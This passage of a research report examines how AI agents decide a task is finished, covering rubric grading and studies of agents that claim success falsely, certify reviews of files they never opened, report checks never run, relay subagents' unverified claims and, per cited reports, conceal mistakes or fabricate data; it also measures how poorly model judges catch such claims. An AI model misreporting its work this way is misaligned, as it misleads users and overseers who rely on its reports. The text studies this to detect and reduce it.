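Later designs were usually better, but the engineer regularly preferred one from the middle of a run, so a harness that returns only the last version will sometimes return a worse one. Keeping every version seems an easy precaution. Stopping as soon as the user is happy with a design can also miss a more inventive one. The ninth museum page was polished and conventional. For the tenth, the generator discarded it and built a three-dimensional gallery with paintings on the walls, the most inventive result the engineer describes.

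The wording of the criteria also shaped the work. The phrase "museum quality" pushed designs towards one look. Even first versions, made before any critique, were better than pages made without the criteria. The criteria served as both instructions and tests, so a bias in their wording would affect both the design and its grade, and the evaluator would have trouble noticing it.

With a newer model, Opus 4.6, the engineer dropped the sprints and had the evaluator inspect the whole application after the build. The evaluator still found important gaps, such as a record button in a music program that switched on and off without recording anything.

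### Rubrics: who writes them and how they add up

A list of criteria like this is called a rubric, a term borrowed from school and university marking. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric as an explicit, structured set of criteria that a grader can check separately. Many recent rubrics consist of yes-or-no items.

In commercial tools the user usually writes the rubric before work begins. The tool described in Anthropic's *Define outcomes* requires a rubric and returns the work for revision until a separate grader passes it or it reaches the iteration limit (3 by default, 20 at most). The documentation warns that vague criteria produce noisy grades and recommends "The CSV contains a price column with numeric values" over "The data looks good". Its sample rubric for a financial model still requires growth assumptions to be "reasonable",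 which the grader must judge. Users without a rubric can have Claude analyse a good example and turn the analysis into criteria.

Benchmarks for professional work mostly rely on experts for their rubrics. The 4,014 rubric items in *LifeSearch* (2026), about 20 per task, carry weights from 0 to 1. In *PRBench* (2025), finance and legal experts chose weights from −10 to +10, so a response loses points for a bad enough feature. In *Xpertbench* (2026), a model drafted each rubric and experts revised it. Humans wrote all 2,593 criteria in *ResearchRubrics* (2025), because people who only correct a model's draft may stay too close to it.

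The usual score is a weighted share of the items met:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad c_i \in \{0,1\}.$$

A report can pass a threshold on this score while missing every core finding. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a set of 931 criteria for 65 research questions. Core findings have weight 3 and make up 14% of the criteria, supporting points have weight 2 and make up 51%, and minor details have weight 1 and make up 35%. With these proportions, a report that misses every core finding but meets all the other criteria scores $(35 + 102)/179$, or about 77%, so a harness that stops at 75% would accept it. Making the core criteria compulsory, like the hard thresholds in Anthropic's harness, avoids this.

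Models judge answers less accurately with rubrics they write themselves than with rubrics written by humans. Zhang and colleagues collected 1,147 pairs of answers in which the worse answer often looks better, for example because it is longer. Seven models chose the better answer in 47 to 60% of cases with their own rubrics, and in 73 to 85% with human rubrics. The pairs were deliberately hard, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary work. Generating more rubrics didn't close the gap. Depending on the method, the models' rubrics covered only 26 to 54% of the human criteria, and at least half of the models' criteria matched nothing that the human annotators considered necessary.

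For the savings question, the human rubric required an answer to notice that the rate was missing and ask for it, while the model's rubric tested the arithmetic. A judge using the model's rubric rejected the answer that asked for the rate and accepted one that assumed 3% without saying so. A loop that used such a rubric as its stopping rule would send an agent back to work after it had correctly asked for the rate.

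These models wrote rubrics for other models' answers. An agent that writes its own rubric may also choose criteria it can easily meet, which is a reason to have the evaluator review a sprint contract. Training improves rubrics somewhat. In *C2* (2026), it reduced the share of a small model's rubrics that missed a key requirement from 21% to 10%, and the share too vague to apply from 34% to 5%.

### Can better criteria make any task checkable?

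Wei points out in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* that some tasks, such as sudoku, are much easier to check than to solve. An ambitious extension of this idea is that good enough criteria can make this true of any task. The museum website offers some support, since Claude could not consistently answer whether a design was beautiful but could grade it against stated principles, and the designs improved.

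In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a harder test based on legal work, 51 lawyers assessed answers to 30 realistic tasks. A model wrote the answers, following instructions to make them excellent, good or intermediate. The lawyers either scored answers with an expert rubric or chose the better of two. Averaged over tasks, the ranking from the comparisons had a correlation of 0.908 with the intended order of quality, while the ranking from the rubrics had a correlation of only 0.150. The comparisons also took less than half as long as the rubric scoring.

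Pooling many lawyers' judgements makes that difference look larger than it is. Individual comparisons favoured the answer intended to be better 66.9% of the time, and rubric scores did so 54.2% of the time (chance is 50%). Yang and colleagues also estimate that about two-thirds of the comparisons' advantage over chance is associated with length. Without that portion, the comparisons would be right about 56% of the time, hardly better than the rubrics, although a longer legal answer may be more thorough. Comparisons are also less useful for deciding when to stop, because the better of two drafts may still be unacceptable.

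One defense of the claim is that these rubrics were not good enough. When GPT-5.4 graded, removing the point deductions made its rubric scores follow the intended order much better. But good criteria don't guarantee a good verdict. *SoK* (2026), a review of legal grading, reports a Polish study in which a model judge had both the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis. The judge gave three model-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100, although the examiners had failed all three for fundamental errors, with 8 to 37 points.

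Another objection to rubrics is mathematical. Chen and colleagues cite a theorem that for any fixed, finite set of criteria, there is some true measure of quality that has zero correlation with the rubric's scores. This rules out a single rubric that works for every possible task, but the proposal is to write a new rubric for each task, which the theorem doesn't rule out.

The best reply is that criteria can make a task checkable by changing it. "Does this follow our principles for good design?" gets more consistent answers than "is this beautiful?", but a page can follow every principle and still be dull. In the previous section's terms, precise criteria bring the checked condition $C$ closer to the written condition $W$, but they bring $W$ closer to the intended condition $I$ only if somebody can say beforehand what they want. The user who left out an interest rate can do that, while the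 engineer who admired the three-dimensional gallery probably could not have, because the idea was new to them.

The claim is therefore close to true for underspecified tasks and only partly true for open-ended ones. The part that holds can still help an agent decide when to stop. Chen and colleagues conclude that rubrics separate poor work from acceptable work better than they separate good work from excellent, and an agent that stops once its work is acceptable needs only the first distinction. A practical compromise is to automate the checks that have a definite answer and leave the rest to people. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) does this by combining yes-or-no checks specific to each task with five broader criteria, which former consultants grade.

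## The agent's own judgement that it is done

Clear criteria help an agent stop only if something checks whether they have been met. Most of the frameworks that Wang and colleagues examined leave this check to the agent's own model.

### How a model produces a stop

A language model generates its output in small pieces called tokens, and picks each one from a probability distribution that depends on its input and on what it has generated so far. It produces a stopping signal in the same way. If $h_t$ is everything in the model's input at step $t$, the chance that it stops there is

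$$P(\text{stop} \mid h_t).$$

The actual state of the world, $s_t$, affects the decision only through the tool results and images in $h_t$, so it does not appear in this expression. If a robot's camera shows the same image whether or not a switch has worked, the model is equally likely to stop in both cases.

The input also contains the request, or what remains of it after the harness has summarised a long run. The model may overlook part of even a complete request. Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Are We There Yet?*, recorded 1,258 commands that eight blind people gave to a desktop agent over three weeks. GPT-5 lost at least one of the user's requirements in 89 of the 431 runs that it only partly completed, although its input included the user's command. For example, when asked to change the font to Arial and the size to 14, agents sometimes changed only the font.

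Training determines how the model responds to a given input. Suppose it pays 1 for a correct claim of success, nothing for an honest failure or for running out of steps, and $-c$ for a false claim. A model that has run out of useful actions, and for which success has probability $p$, then gains by claiming success when

$$p - (1-p)\,c > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

If false claims carry no penalty, claiming success raises the agent's expected reward however unlikely success is. If the penalty is $c = 1$, claiming success raises expected reward only when success is more likely than not. The studies below tested models that were already trained, so they give only indirect evidence about the effects of training.

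### Finishing a task and knowing it

*Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduces VIGIL, a test that scores these two things separately. It has 1,000 episodes in simulated houses. At each step the agent gets one first-person colour picture and a text record of up to 20 earlier turns. It can move, look up or down, act on the object at a chosen pixel, or report. It gets no feedback on whether an action worked. The record contains no earlier pictures, so the agent can compare before and after only through its own notes.

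The episodes fall into eight families of 125. Four test a single skill within 5 to 20 steps: clicking on a visible object, walking to one, finding one that is out of view, or stating whether a visible object is on or off, open or closed. The other four combine skills, such as walking to a refrigerator and opening it, and allow 25 to 40 steps.

To end an episode itself, the agent must submit a report with a status such as "success", "fail" or "closed". Otherwise the episode ends when the agent runs out of steps or makes too many invalid actions. With $G$ as the goal and $s_T$ as the final state, the two scores are

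$$W = \mathbf{1}[s_T \text{ meets } G], \qquad B = W \times \mathbf{1}[\text{the run ends with a report that matches } s_T].$$

ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8 and the open model InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal almost equally often ($W$ of 40.4% and 39.9%), but InternVL correctly reported reaching it much less often ($B$ of 17.4%, compared with 37.1% for Doubao). Doubao reached the goal in 404 episodes and reported this correctly in 371. In the other 33, it made no report in 17 and a wrong one in 16. InternVL reached the goal in 399 episodes and reported this correctly in only 174. It never reported at all in 201 of the other 225, and most of its actions after reaching the goal were further movements around the house.

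The contrast is clearest in the clicking tasks. Doubao clicked the right object in 96 of 125 episodes and correctly reported 94 of those, while InternVL clicked the right object in 99 and correctly reported only 20. These tasks are a slightly odd test of judgement, because the click changes nothing in the house and the next picture contains no sign that it worked. An agent has to rely on its own aim, and one that waits for evidence will use up its five steps. But InternVL also did poorly on tasks where the evidence is usually visible. When it had to walk to an object and then open it, switch it or pick it up, it reached the goal 39 times and reported this correctly 9 times.

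### Reporting too readily and not reporting at all

Chen and colleagues analysed ten models in detail and found two main kinds of failure at the end of an episode. Some models reported that the task was done in nearly every episode, whether or not they had reached the goal. Others often kept going until they ran out of steps.

| Model | Goal reached ($W$) | Also reported correctly ($B$) | Made a report when the goal was unmet | Made no report when the goal was met |
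|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 56.4% | 57.4% | 0.7% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% | 37.1% | 61.1% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.2% | 24.7% | 85.7% | 1.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2% | 21.1% | 91.7% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 39.2% | 18.9% | 42.1% | 42.3% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9% | 17.4% | 14.1% | 50.4% |

The fourth column includes honest reports of failure, so it is not a rate of false claims. Claude Sonnet 4 ended 69.9% of its episodes with a wrong report, and GPT-5.4 ended 54.0% of its episodes that way. Of Claude's 699 wrong reports, 650 were claims of success, compared with 302 of GPT-5.4's 540. When models correctly reported reaching a goal, they did so an average of 0.9 to 1.9 steps after reaching it, so slow reporting was a minor problem compared with wrong and missing reports.

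A model can have a small gap between $W$ and $B$ even if its reports are unreliable. Claude's gap is only 4.1 points because it reports almost every time, so it rarely fails to report a goal it has reached. Chen and colleagues also rescored all the runs as if each had ended with the report "success". This raised InternVL's $B$ from 17.4% to 29.1% and Qwen3-VL-32B's from 18.9% to 28.9%, so both models would have scored better by always reporting success than by judging for themselves. The other eight models scored lower, but only because "success" is never a valid answer in the task family that asks whether a microwave is open. In the other seven families, always reporting success earns full credit for every goal reached, since $B$ has no penalty for a false claim ($c = 0$ in the formula above).

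Removing the prompt's two warnings against claiming success based on appearances changed $B$ by at most 4.8 points in the 20 open models tested, and InternVL still ran out of steps about as often. The warnings therefore don't seem to explain most of the missing reports. How a model has been prepared seems to matter more. Qwen3-VL-32B comes in a version that answers directly, shown in the table, and one that reasons first. The reasoning version failed to report only 6.8% of the goals it reached, but it also reported success more often when the goal was unmet (55.0%) and reached fewer goals.

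### What feedback on actions changed

Agents in VIGIL often waste steps by walking into obstacles or reaching for objects that are too far away. To test whether this caused the bad endings, Chen and colleagues reran the episodes with two yes-or-no signals after each action, showing whether the path was blocked and whether the object was out of reach. Neither signal indicates whether the task is finished.

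Four models gained a lot on both scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, gained 13.9 points in $W$ and 13.0 in $B$, and Doubao gained 12.1 and 12.6. The other six gained at most 4.5 points in $W$ and 3.0 in $B$. InternVL ran into far fewer obstacles, but its share of episodes without a report barely changed. Claude Sonnet 4 took 10.8 steps per episode instead of 6.8. Its wrong reports fell by 23 points, but it ran out of steps more often, and its $B$ rose by only 0.9 points.

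Chen and colleagues conclude that better execution helps only those models whose reports already follow the state of the task. This fits the results, but the four models that gained most also started with the four highest $B$ scores. They may simply be more capable and make better use of any information. The experiment shows that obstacles alone cannot explain the failures of the other six models.

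### Progress reports from customer-service agents

A model that misjudges when a task is finished might have lost track of the task much earlier. Wang and colleagues tested this on the telecom tasks in τ²-bench, in which an agent helps a simulated customer with problems such as a slow mobile connection. They told each agent to end every message to the customer with one of four tags: still gathering information, ready to act, something has changed but the task is unfinished, or completed. A program determined the correct tag by replaying the conversation and reading the state of the environment. Before the first action, the program accepted either of the first two tags.

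| Model | Correct before acting | Correct mid-task | Correct after completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100.0% | 48.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.6% | 74.1% | 63.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 94.7% | 63.6% |

The older models nearly always gave the wrong stage in the middle of a task but were mostly right at the end. Among the five models that did worst mid-task, 82 to 90% of the wrong but readable tags named a stage that the agent had already passed. A harness that read such a tag would correctly keep the loop running despite the error. The other 10 to 18% marked the task complete too early and would have stopped the loop.

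The newest models have the opposite problem and sometimes tag a finished task as still being at an earlier stage. GPT-6 Astra made no errors mid-task, but it gave the correct tag less than half the time after the task was complete. Every wrong tag that Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Opus 5 gave after completion was for an earlier stage.

Much of this apparent failure to recognise completion may be reasonable caution. In many of these tasks the customer repairs their own phone, and the agent learns the result only from the customer's next message. Astra never gave the "completed" tag at the 42 checkpoints where the customer had not yet indicated that the problem was solved. Nor did it give the tag at the 18 checkpoints that followed a transfer to a human colleague, where "completed" could easily mean that the customer's problem is fixed. Astra was right at 65 of the remaining 75 checkpoints,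 or 87%. Wang and colleagues identified customer confirmations by keywords and do not claim that caution caused the errors.

Formatting also caused problems. Astra wrapped every reply in a data format that the original parser rejected, so it scored zero at all three stages until the researchers removed the wrapper. Four other models mostly left the tag out. A harness that relied on these tags would have received little or nothing usable from these five models, however well they understood the task.

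### Scripted checkpoints

Natural conversations rarely reach some stages, so Wang and colleagues also built StageIF, which gives models fixed histories from 12 scripted two-step tasks. In one, a user wants to move a meeting to Friday at 14:00 and then notify the participants. The history stops after the meeting has been moved, and the model should tell the user what comes next and add the tag for an unfinished task.

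Most models did much worse at earlier checkpoints than at the end. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, was right at 14.0% of checkpoints after the first step and 75.0% after the last. Wrong tags explain little of this gap, since they accounted for at most 13.6% of outcomes at any stage. More often, the model left out the tag or called the notification tool when it should have reported. A model that sends the notification immediately has broken the reporting rule, but it may still have judged the task's status correctly.

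The researchers then put the true stage into the model's input, so the model no longer had to work it out. For the six models with a clear gap between the earlier checkpoints and the last, this closed at most about a sixth of the gap, even at the upper end of the margin of error. A reminder to add the tag raised accuracy by at most 9.3 points.

In another variation, when one step remained, the researchers removed the tool for it and said that another system would handle it. This raised false reports of completion from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine models, although the notification still had not gone out. Some models may have used "completed" to mean that they had nothing left to do. A harness that stops on this word would still end the run with the task unfinished.

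The newest models are cautious about judging a task finished in τ²-bench, but not in StageIF. Opus 5 recognised 63.6% of finished tasks in τ²-bench and 98.8% in StageIF. StageIF's scripted histories contain the results of both steps, so the model does not need a customer to confirm them.

### Robot arms and desktop programs

The newest models make the opposite error when they control a robot. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) contains 25 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, such as stacking bowls or hanging a mug on a rack. Each agent gets three attempts at each task. The agent moves the arms through tool calls or short programs. It can request pictures, and it receives information about contact and whether each movement was carried out. To stop, it calls "done" and states whether it succeeded. The researchers compare this claim with the result of a hidden checker. An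 overclaim is a claim of success after a failed attempt, and an underclaim is a claim of failure after a successful one.

| Model and harness | Attempts solved (of 75) | Correct claims | Overclaims | Underclaims | No claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 55 | 68 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5, researchers' harness | 37 | 50 | 13 | 0 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 34 | 42 | 11 | 1 | 21 |
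| Gemini 3.6 Flash, researchers' harness | 15 | 18 | 19 | 0 | 38 |

Across all nine combinations of model and harness, there were 74 overclaims and only 2 underclaims. Astra was wrong in 3 of the 57 cases where it claimed success (5%), while Opus 5's claims of success were wrong 27% of the time in both harnesses. Opus 5 made an explicit claim after 50 failed attempts and admitted the failure in 26 of them (52%). Astra admitted it in 14 of 17 (82%).

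Nearly all the runs that ended without a claim had hit a limit on tool calls or time, so nobody knows what the agent would have concluded. Four of Opus 5's runs without a claim had succeeded, and none of Astra's had. Claude Sonnet 5 made no claim in 70 of its 75 attempts, so the fact that it overclaimed only once is weak evidence of good judgement.

Astra and Opus 5 hesitated to report completion in τ²-bench but rarely or never underclaimed in the robot test. The tests differ in too many ways to isolate a cause, but a plausible one is that a customer in τ²-bench eventually confirms the repair, whereas a robot agent has to judge from pictures and contact readings whether a mug is hanging on its rack.

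In the desktop study, Kodandaram and colleagues used GPT-5 during the three weeks with blind users, then ran the same commands on four other models. GPT-5 fully completed 52.5% of the commands. In the runs it partly completed, it finished 68.3% of the necessary steps on average, so many of them broke down fairly late. In 17.6% of these partial runs, the agent stopped too early, carried on without changing anything useful, or repeated an action. Across all five models, the figure was 19.1%.

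In one Excel run, the agent created a new sheet but failed to output "done", and it kept pressing the button, adding more sheets. The first press had probably met the success condition and the later ones broke it. In Word, an agent had to save a file as a PDF. It found the export option and selected PDF but never clicked the final Save button, so it didn't create the PDF.

### Poor perception, poor tracking or a way out

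An agent that wrongly ends a task may have misread what it observed, or lost track of what it had done and what remained. It may also report that it is done just to stop working, whatever the state of the task. These causes need different remedies, but the experiments only partly distinguish between them.

Perception is easiest to isolate in VIGIL's questions about visible objects, because the agent doesn't have to change anything. GPT-5.4 met the world condition in 92.8% of these episodes, but it both met the condition and reported correctly in only 72.0%. In one episode, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 correctly reported that a microwave was closed, while Doubao reported from the same starting view that it was open, which is hard to explain except as a perceptual error. Some failures on these questions aren't perceptual. RoboBrain2.5-4B, a model trained for robotics, scored zero because it answered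 "success" or "fail" where the question required "open" or "closed". A perceptual error is also an unlikely explanation for the extra Excel sheets, since the model received a structured description of the controls on the screen as well as a screenshot.

The best evidence that models lose track of the current stage is that older models in τ²-bench kept naming stages they had already passed. StageIF seems to offer only weak evidence against this explanation. Supplying the true stage barely helped there, but most of the failures were missing tags and premature tool calls, which better tracking would not be expected to fix. A decisive test would be to supply the true stage in τ²-bench, where the wrong tags occurred.

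The timing of false success claims in VIGIL is evidence that agents report success to get out of a task. Depending on the model, 65 to 88% of these claims came when the agent had made no measurable progress, meaning it had neither moved closer to the object nor changed anything relevant. Chen and colleagues point out that a model might still sincerely misjudge the situation, and their design can't distinguish between the two explanations. Claude Sonnet 4's wrong reports dropped after it received action feedback, but this is equally ambiguous, because the feedback may have corrected a false belief that an action had worked or given the model something else to try. Removing a tool in StageIF had the effect we would expect if agents report completion to get out of a task, but the ambiguity of "completed" weakens that evidence too.

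A more direct test is to ask the model about the state of the task in a separate query that does not end the run. Wang and colleagues did this for two groups of replies. When models had left out the tag, they answered the separate query correctly 98% of the time. This suggests that they could identify the state but had failed to report it. However, the correct answer was "needs information" in every case, so a model that always gave this answer would have scored 100%. When models had wrongly reported completion, they repeated the error in all 820 follow-ups. Deleting the false report from the history raised the share of correct answers to at most 0.6%.

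The repeated errors are evidence against the explanation that the model gave its answer only to end the task, since repeating the answer did not end it. Asking about a specific fact, such as whether the participants have received the notification, would also remove the doubt about what "completed" means. A harness can often recover a missing report by asking for one, but asking the same model again is a poor way to catch a false claim.

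## Claiming success when the task is not done

An agent can end a task badly by stopping early, by reporting a false result, or by reporting work it never did. These errors often occur together, but each can occur alone:

- Stopping early: an agent has to check 240 mathematical proofs, reads 150 and lists the 90 it skipped. The review is incomplete, but the report is true.
- Reporting a false result: an agent reads every file of a payments program, overlooks a flaw in its access rules and reports that the program is ready for release. It did all the work it describes and reached the wrong conclusion.
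- Reporting work that never happened: Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) describes an agent that repaired a missing link on a web page. It listed the link under "Verified working", although a sign-in screen kept it from seeing the page. The link was probably there, but the agent had not checked.

A test of the final state can show that an agent reported a false result, but not that it reported a check it never ran. Detecting that requires comparing the agent's report with its trajectory, the record of its actions.

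### How often failed runs end in a claim of success

Advani looked for false successes in 9,876 τ²-bench runs from the benchmark's public leaderboard, by eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The benchmark had scored 1,730 of these runs as failures. Advani searched the agent's last message in each failed run for two sets of phrases: claims of completion, such as "successfully", "has been" and "you're all set", and admissions, handovers and open questions, such as "I cannot" and "shall I proceed". A run counted as a false success if the message matched only the first set, as an honest failure if it matched only the second, and as ambiguous otherwise.

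| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 21% |

The last three columns give shares of the failed runs. As a share of all runs, false successes made up 6%.

Human labels agreed with the phrase-based labels in 183 of 200 sampled runs, but the phrases show only that a message claims some completed action. If an agent cancels a booking in violation of the policy and writes "your booking has been cancelled", the run correctly counts as a false success because the success condition doesn't hold, even though the agent's statement is true.

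The rate varied between models, from 13% of failed runs for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model reasons at length before it answers, but Advani found that it used that reasoning to argue that the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

Only 15 of the failed telecom runs were false successes. Telecom customers operate their own phones during the task, so they can tell the agent that the connection still doesn't work. Advani suggests that this independent check suppresses false claims, which is consistent with how GPT-6 Astra often waits for the customer's confirmation on the same tasks. But telecom is the only such domain in the data, and its tasks and policy also differ from the others, so the low rate can't be attributed to the customer's check with confidence. The phrase list may also miss some telecom claims, since many of its phrases concern bookings,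 orders and refunds. Even if every ambiguous telecom run was a false success, the rate would be 21%, less than half the airline rate.

To measure false success without relying on wording, Advani used AppWorld, where agents write "success" or "fail" to a status field when they finish. Among 1,879 failed runs with a status, 1,425 (75.8%) had the status "success". This is a much narrower figure than it looks:

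- It covers only failed runs, so it is not the share of all runs that end in a false claim.
- It leaves out runs that ended without a status. The two agent designs in the sample produced 1,042 of these, and counting them as failures would lower the share to about 49%.
- It leaves out two other designs that wrote "success" whenever they wrote a status, because such a status contains no self-assessment.
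- The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder, which are all from 2023 or 2024.

The share was highest on the easiest tasks (88.2%) and lowest on the hardest (70.1%). On easy tasks, agents that falsely claimed success had made 23 calls on average, compared with 37 for agents that admitted failure. Many of the agents that falsely claimed success had apparently given up looking early.

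### Model judges and word counts

Advani also tested whether a second model could catch these false successes. Five judge models read τ²-bench transcripts, decided whether the agent had completed the task, and stated their confidence. Advani converted the answers into failure scores and measured them by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here it equals the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen real success, with ties counting as half:

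$$\text{AUROC} = P(f_{false} > f_{real}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(f_{false} = f_{real}).$$

The best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.640, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. No judge exceeded 0.640 even when given checklists, step-by-step instructions, or the full task specification, which includes the expected actions.

Advani's explanation is that confident closing language sways the judges. Three of them gave lower failure scores, by 0.27 to 0.36, to runs that confidently claimed success than to runs that admitted failure, regardless of the actual outcome. This probably explains only part of the judges' errors. Deleting the closing message raised Sonnet's AUROC from 0.576 to 0.640 but lowered DeepSeek-R1's from 0.573 to 0.551. If the closing message had been the main problem, deleting it should have helped much more. The judges also seem to have had trouble comparing the tool calls with what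 the task required.

A much simpler program did better. It counts the words and two-word phrases in a run, gives less weight to those found in most runs, and learns from labelled examples which ones accompany false success. Different versions reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 on tasks absent from their training data. The program does not check whether a refund exists. It probably relies on patterns in the benchmark, such as which requests the policy tends to forbid. If the policy usually forbids refunds, a message confirming one suggests false success. When Advani trained the program on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to about 0.7.

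Advani also compared how many false successes each method would catch if people reviewed the most suspicious 10% of runs. The classifier caught 72%, though half the runs it flagged were false alarms, and the best judge caught 13%. This comparison is unfair to the judge because the published figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test runs but about 45% of the judge's. Even a perfect judge could have caught only about 22% of them by flagging 10% of runs. AUROC does not depend on that proportion, so 0.83 against 0.64 is the better comparison.

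The AppWorld results (an AUROC of 0.95 for the classifier and at most 0.54 for the judges) are weak evidence of how well these methods catch failures, because every run in that test had failed. The AUROC measures how well a method separates false claims of success from admissions of failure. A perfect judge would call every run a failure and score 0.5, while the classifier predicts whether the agent claimed success, which a harness can read from the status field. The τ²-bench results are more informative, but the judges tested were released in 2024 and 2025.

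### Reviews of files the agent never opened

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) examines agents' reports of work they did not do. Its test, OverclaimBench, has five file-review tasks: a security audit of a billing service, an infrastructure review, a decision on releasing a payments program, a check of 240 proofs, and a work plan for a software team. Each task involves at least 100 files and fits within the models' input limits. In the prompts, the researchers ask agents to report how they scoped their review.

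Eight commercial models ran in their developers' own command-line programs, and four open models ran in Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, but Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, leaving 1,140 runs. A program searched the tool results for lines that occur in only one file and counted a file as touched if at least one such line appeared. An agent could therefore get full credit for a long file after seeing a single line of it.

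In 774 runs (67.9%), the agent left at least one file untouched. Claude Opus 4.8 compared the reports on these runs with the list of untouched files. In 152 runs the agent admitted the gap, in 213 it omitted the gap, and in 409 it explicitly claimed a complete review. Smyth and colleagues call omissions and false claims misleading, and together these make up 80.4% of the incomplete runs. The table shows six of the models, with 100 runs each:

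| Model | Every file touched | Gap admitted | Gap omitted | Complete review falsely claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 |
| Grok 4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |

The explicit false claims, which appeared in 52.8% of incomplete runs, are stronger evidence than the omissions. A targeted search can be sensible for a one-page security brief, and the reader may not need the agent to open every file. Because the prompt asked about scope, failing to mention the unopened files is still misleading, but it is less serious than falsely claiming a complete review. The distinction matters most for Grok, whose reports were misleading in 76% of incomplete runs but contained an explicit false claim in only 10%.

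These rates do not apply to coding agents in general. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour.

Each task also contained one to four planted defects, such as a backup job that reports success when it fails. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. The misses come from the lines an agent hasn't seen, not from the false claim. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when all the lines needed to identify it had appeared in the tool results, and 1.8% of the time otherwise. Agents that admitted their gaps missed more defects, 76.8%, but their users knew that the review was incomplete.

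An agent can read a file without checking it. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single defective proof, in some runs the model restated the faulty step in its correct form and then certified the proof. In those runs it reported that every step had a justification, although the faulty step had none. The model may have recognised a familiar argument and described the usual version instead of the one in the file.

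In a further experiment, six Claude and GPT models had to either hand parts of the review to subagents (additional agents that the main agent starts) or do everything themselves, with 600 runs per condition. With subagents, the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195, and agents reported 69.6% of the planted defects instead of 49.9%. But the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Smyth and colleagues conclude that delegation does not improve honesty.

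The share of all runs with misleading reports is more useful for choosing a harness, and it fell from 46.0% to 30.5% because fewer reviews had gaps. The number of runs in which the agent admitted gaps fell even more sharply, from 66 to 12. Some main agents may have repeated their subagents' false claims without any sign that they were false.

### Research agents and everyday use

Long research projects give agents more opportunities to stop before the evidence supports their conclusions. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested eight combinations of model and harness on 100 tasks based on published scientific papers. Each run had six stages, from forming an idea to reviewing the finished report. It ended when the agent committed its final report, which served as its claim that the task was complete, or when it ran out of budget.

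Fei and colleagues sorted the failures in the 800 trajectories into 45 patterns. They trace these to the lack of what they call a metacognitive loop. The agents don't reliably check their output against their findings, revise it when the two disagree, or question their approach. Such an agent can go through every stage and still stop too early, because the final review is only useful if it can lead to more work.

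Many of these failures can't be seen in the agent's report. An agent may claim a result that its code does not produce, or describe a method that it never ran. A model judge that read only the transcript found 63.5% of the failure patterns that human experts had marked, while one that could also open the files and run code found 80.7%. Fei and colleagues attribute the problem to the models because the same patterns appeared in all eight combinations of model and harness. That is plausible, but no model ran in more than one harness, so the experiment can't properly separate the effects of the model from those of the harness.

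Serious cases seem much less common in ordinary use than in OverclaimBench. Transluce, an AI research organisation, used a model to check 4,788 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. Transluce found severe overselling of success in 1.8% of them, and in 0.1% of 3,627 sessions from its own staff. These figures count only false reports that were blatant or had serious consequences.

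*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Zhang, 2026) examined SWE-chat conversations in which the agent later admitted to a false or unsupported report. Overstated success was the most common type. Dealing with a false report took an average of 4.3 more user messages and 12.71 minutes of recorded response and execution time. The sample can't include false reports that nobody noticed, which may well do more harm.

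Developers have also started to report such behaviour themselves. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with each model, include measurements of false completion claims for the Claude 5 models. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic acknowledges that the model can relay subagents' claims without verifying them. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI lists overclaiming success among the misaligned behaviours in coding traffic.

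In September 2026, OpenAI published six reports of models misbehaving during training or evaluation, including by concealing mistakes and fabricating data. OpenAI warned against treating individual cases as evidence of how often such behaviour occurs (IANS, *OpenAI to publish reports on unauthorised AI behaviour as models hide mistakes*, 2026).

### Mistakes, trained habits or deception

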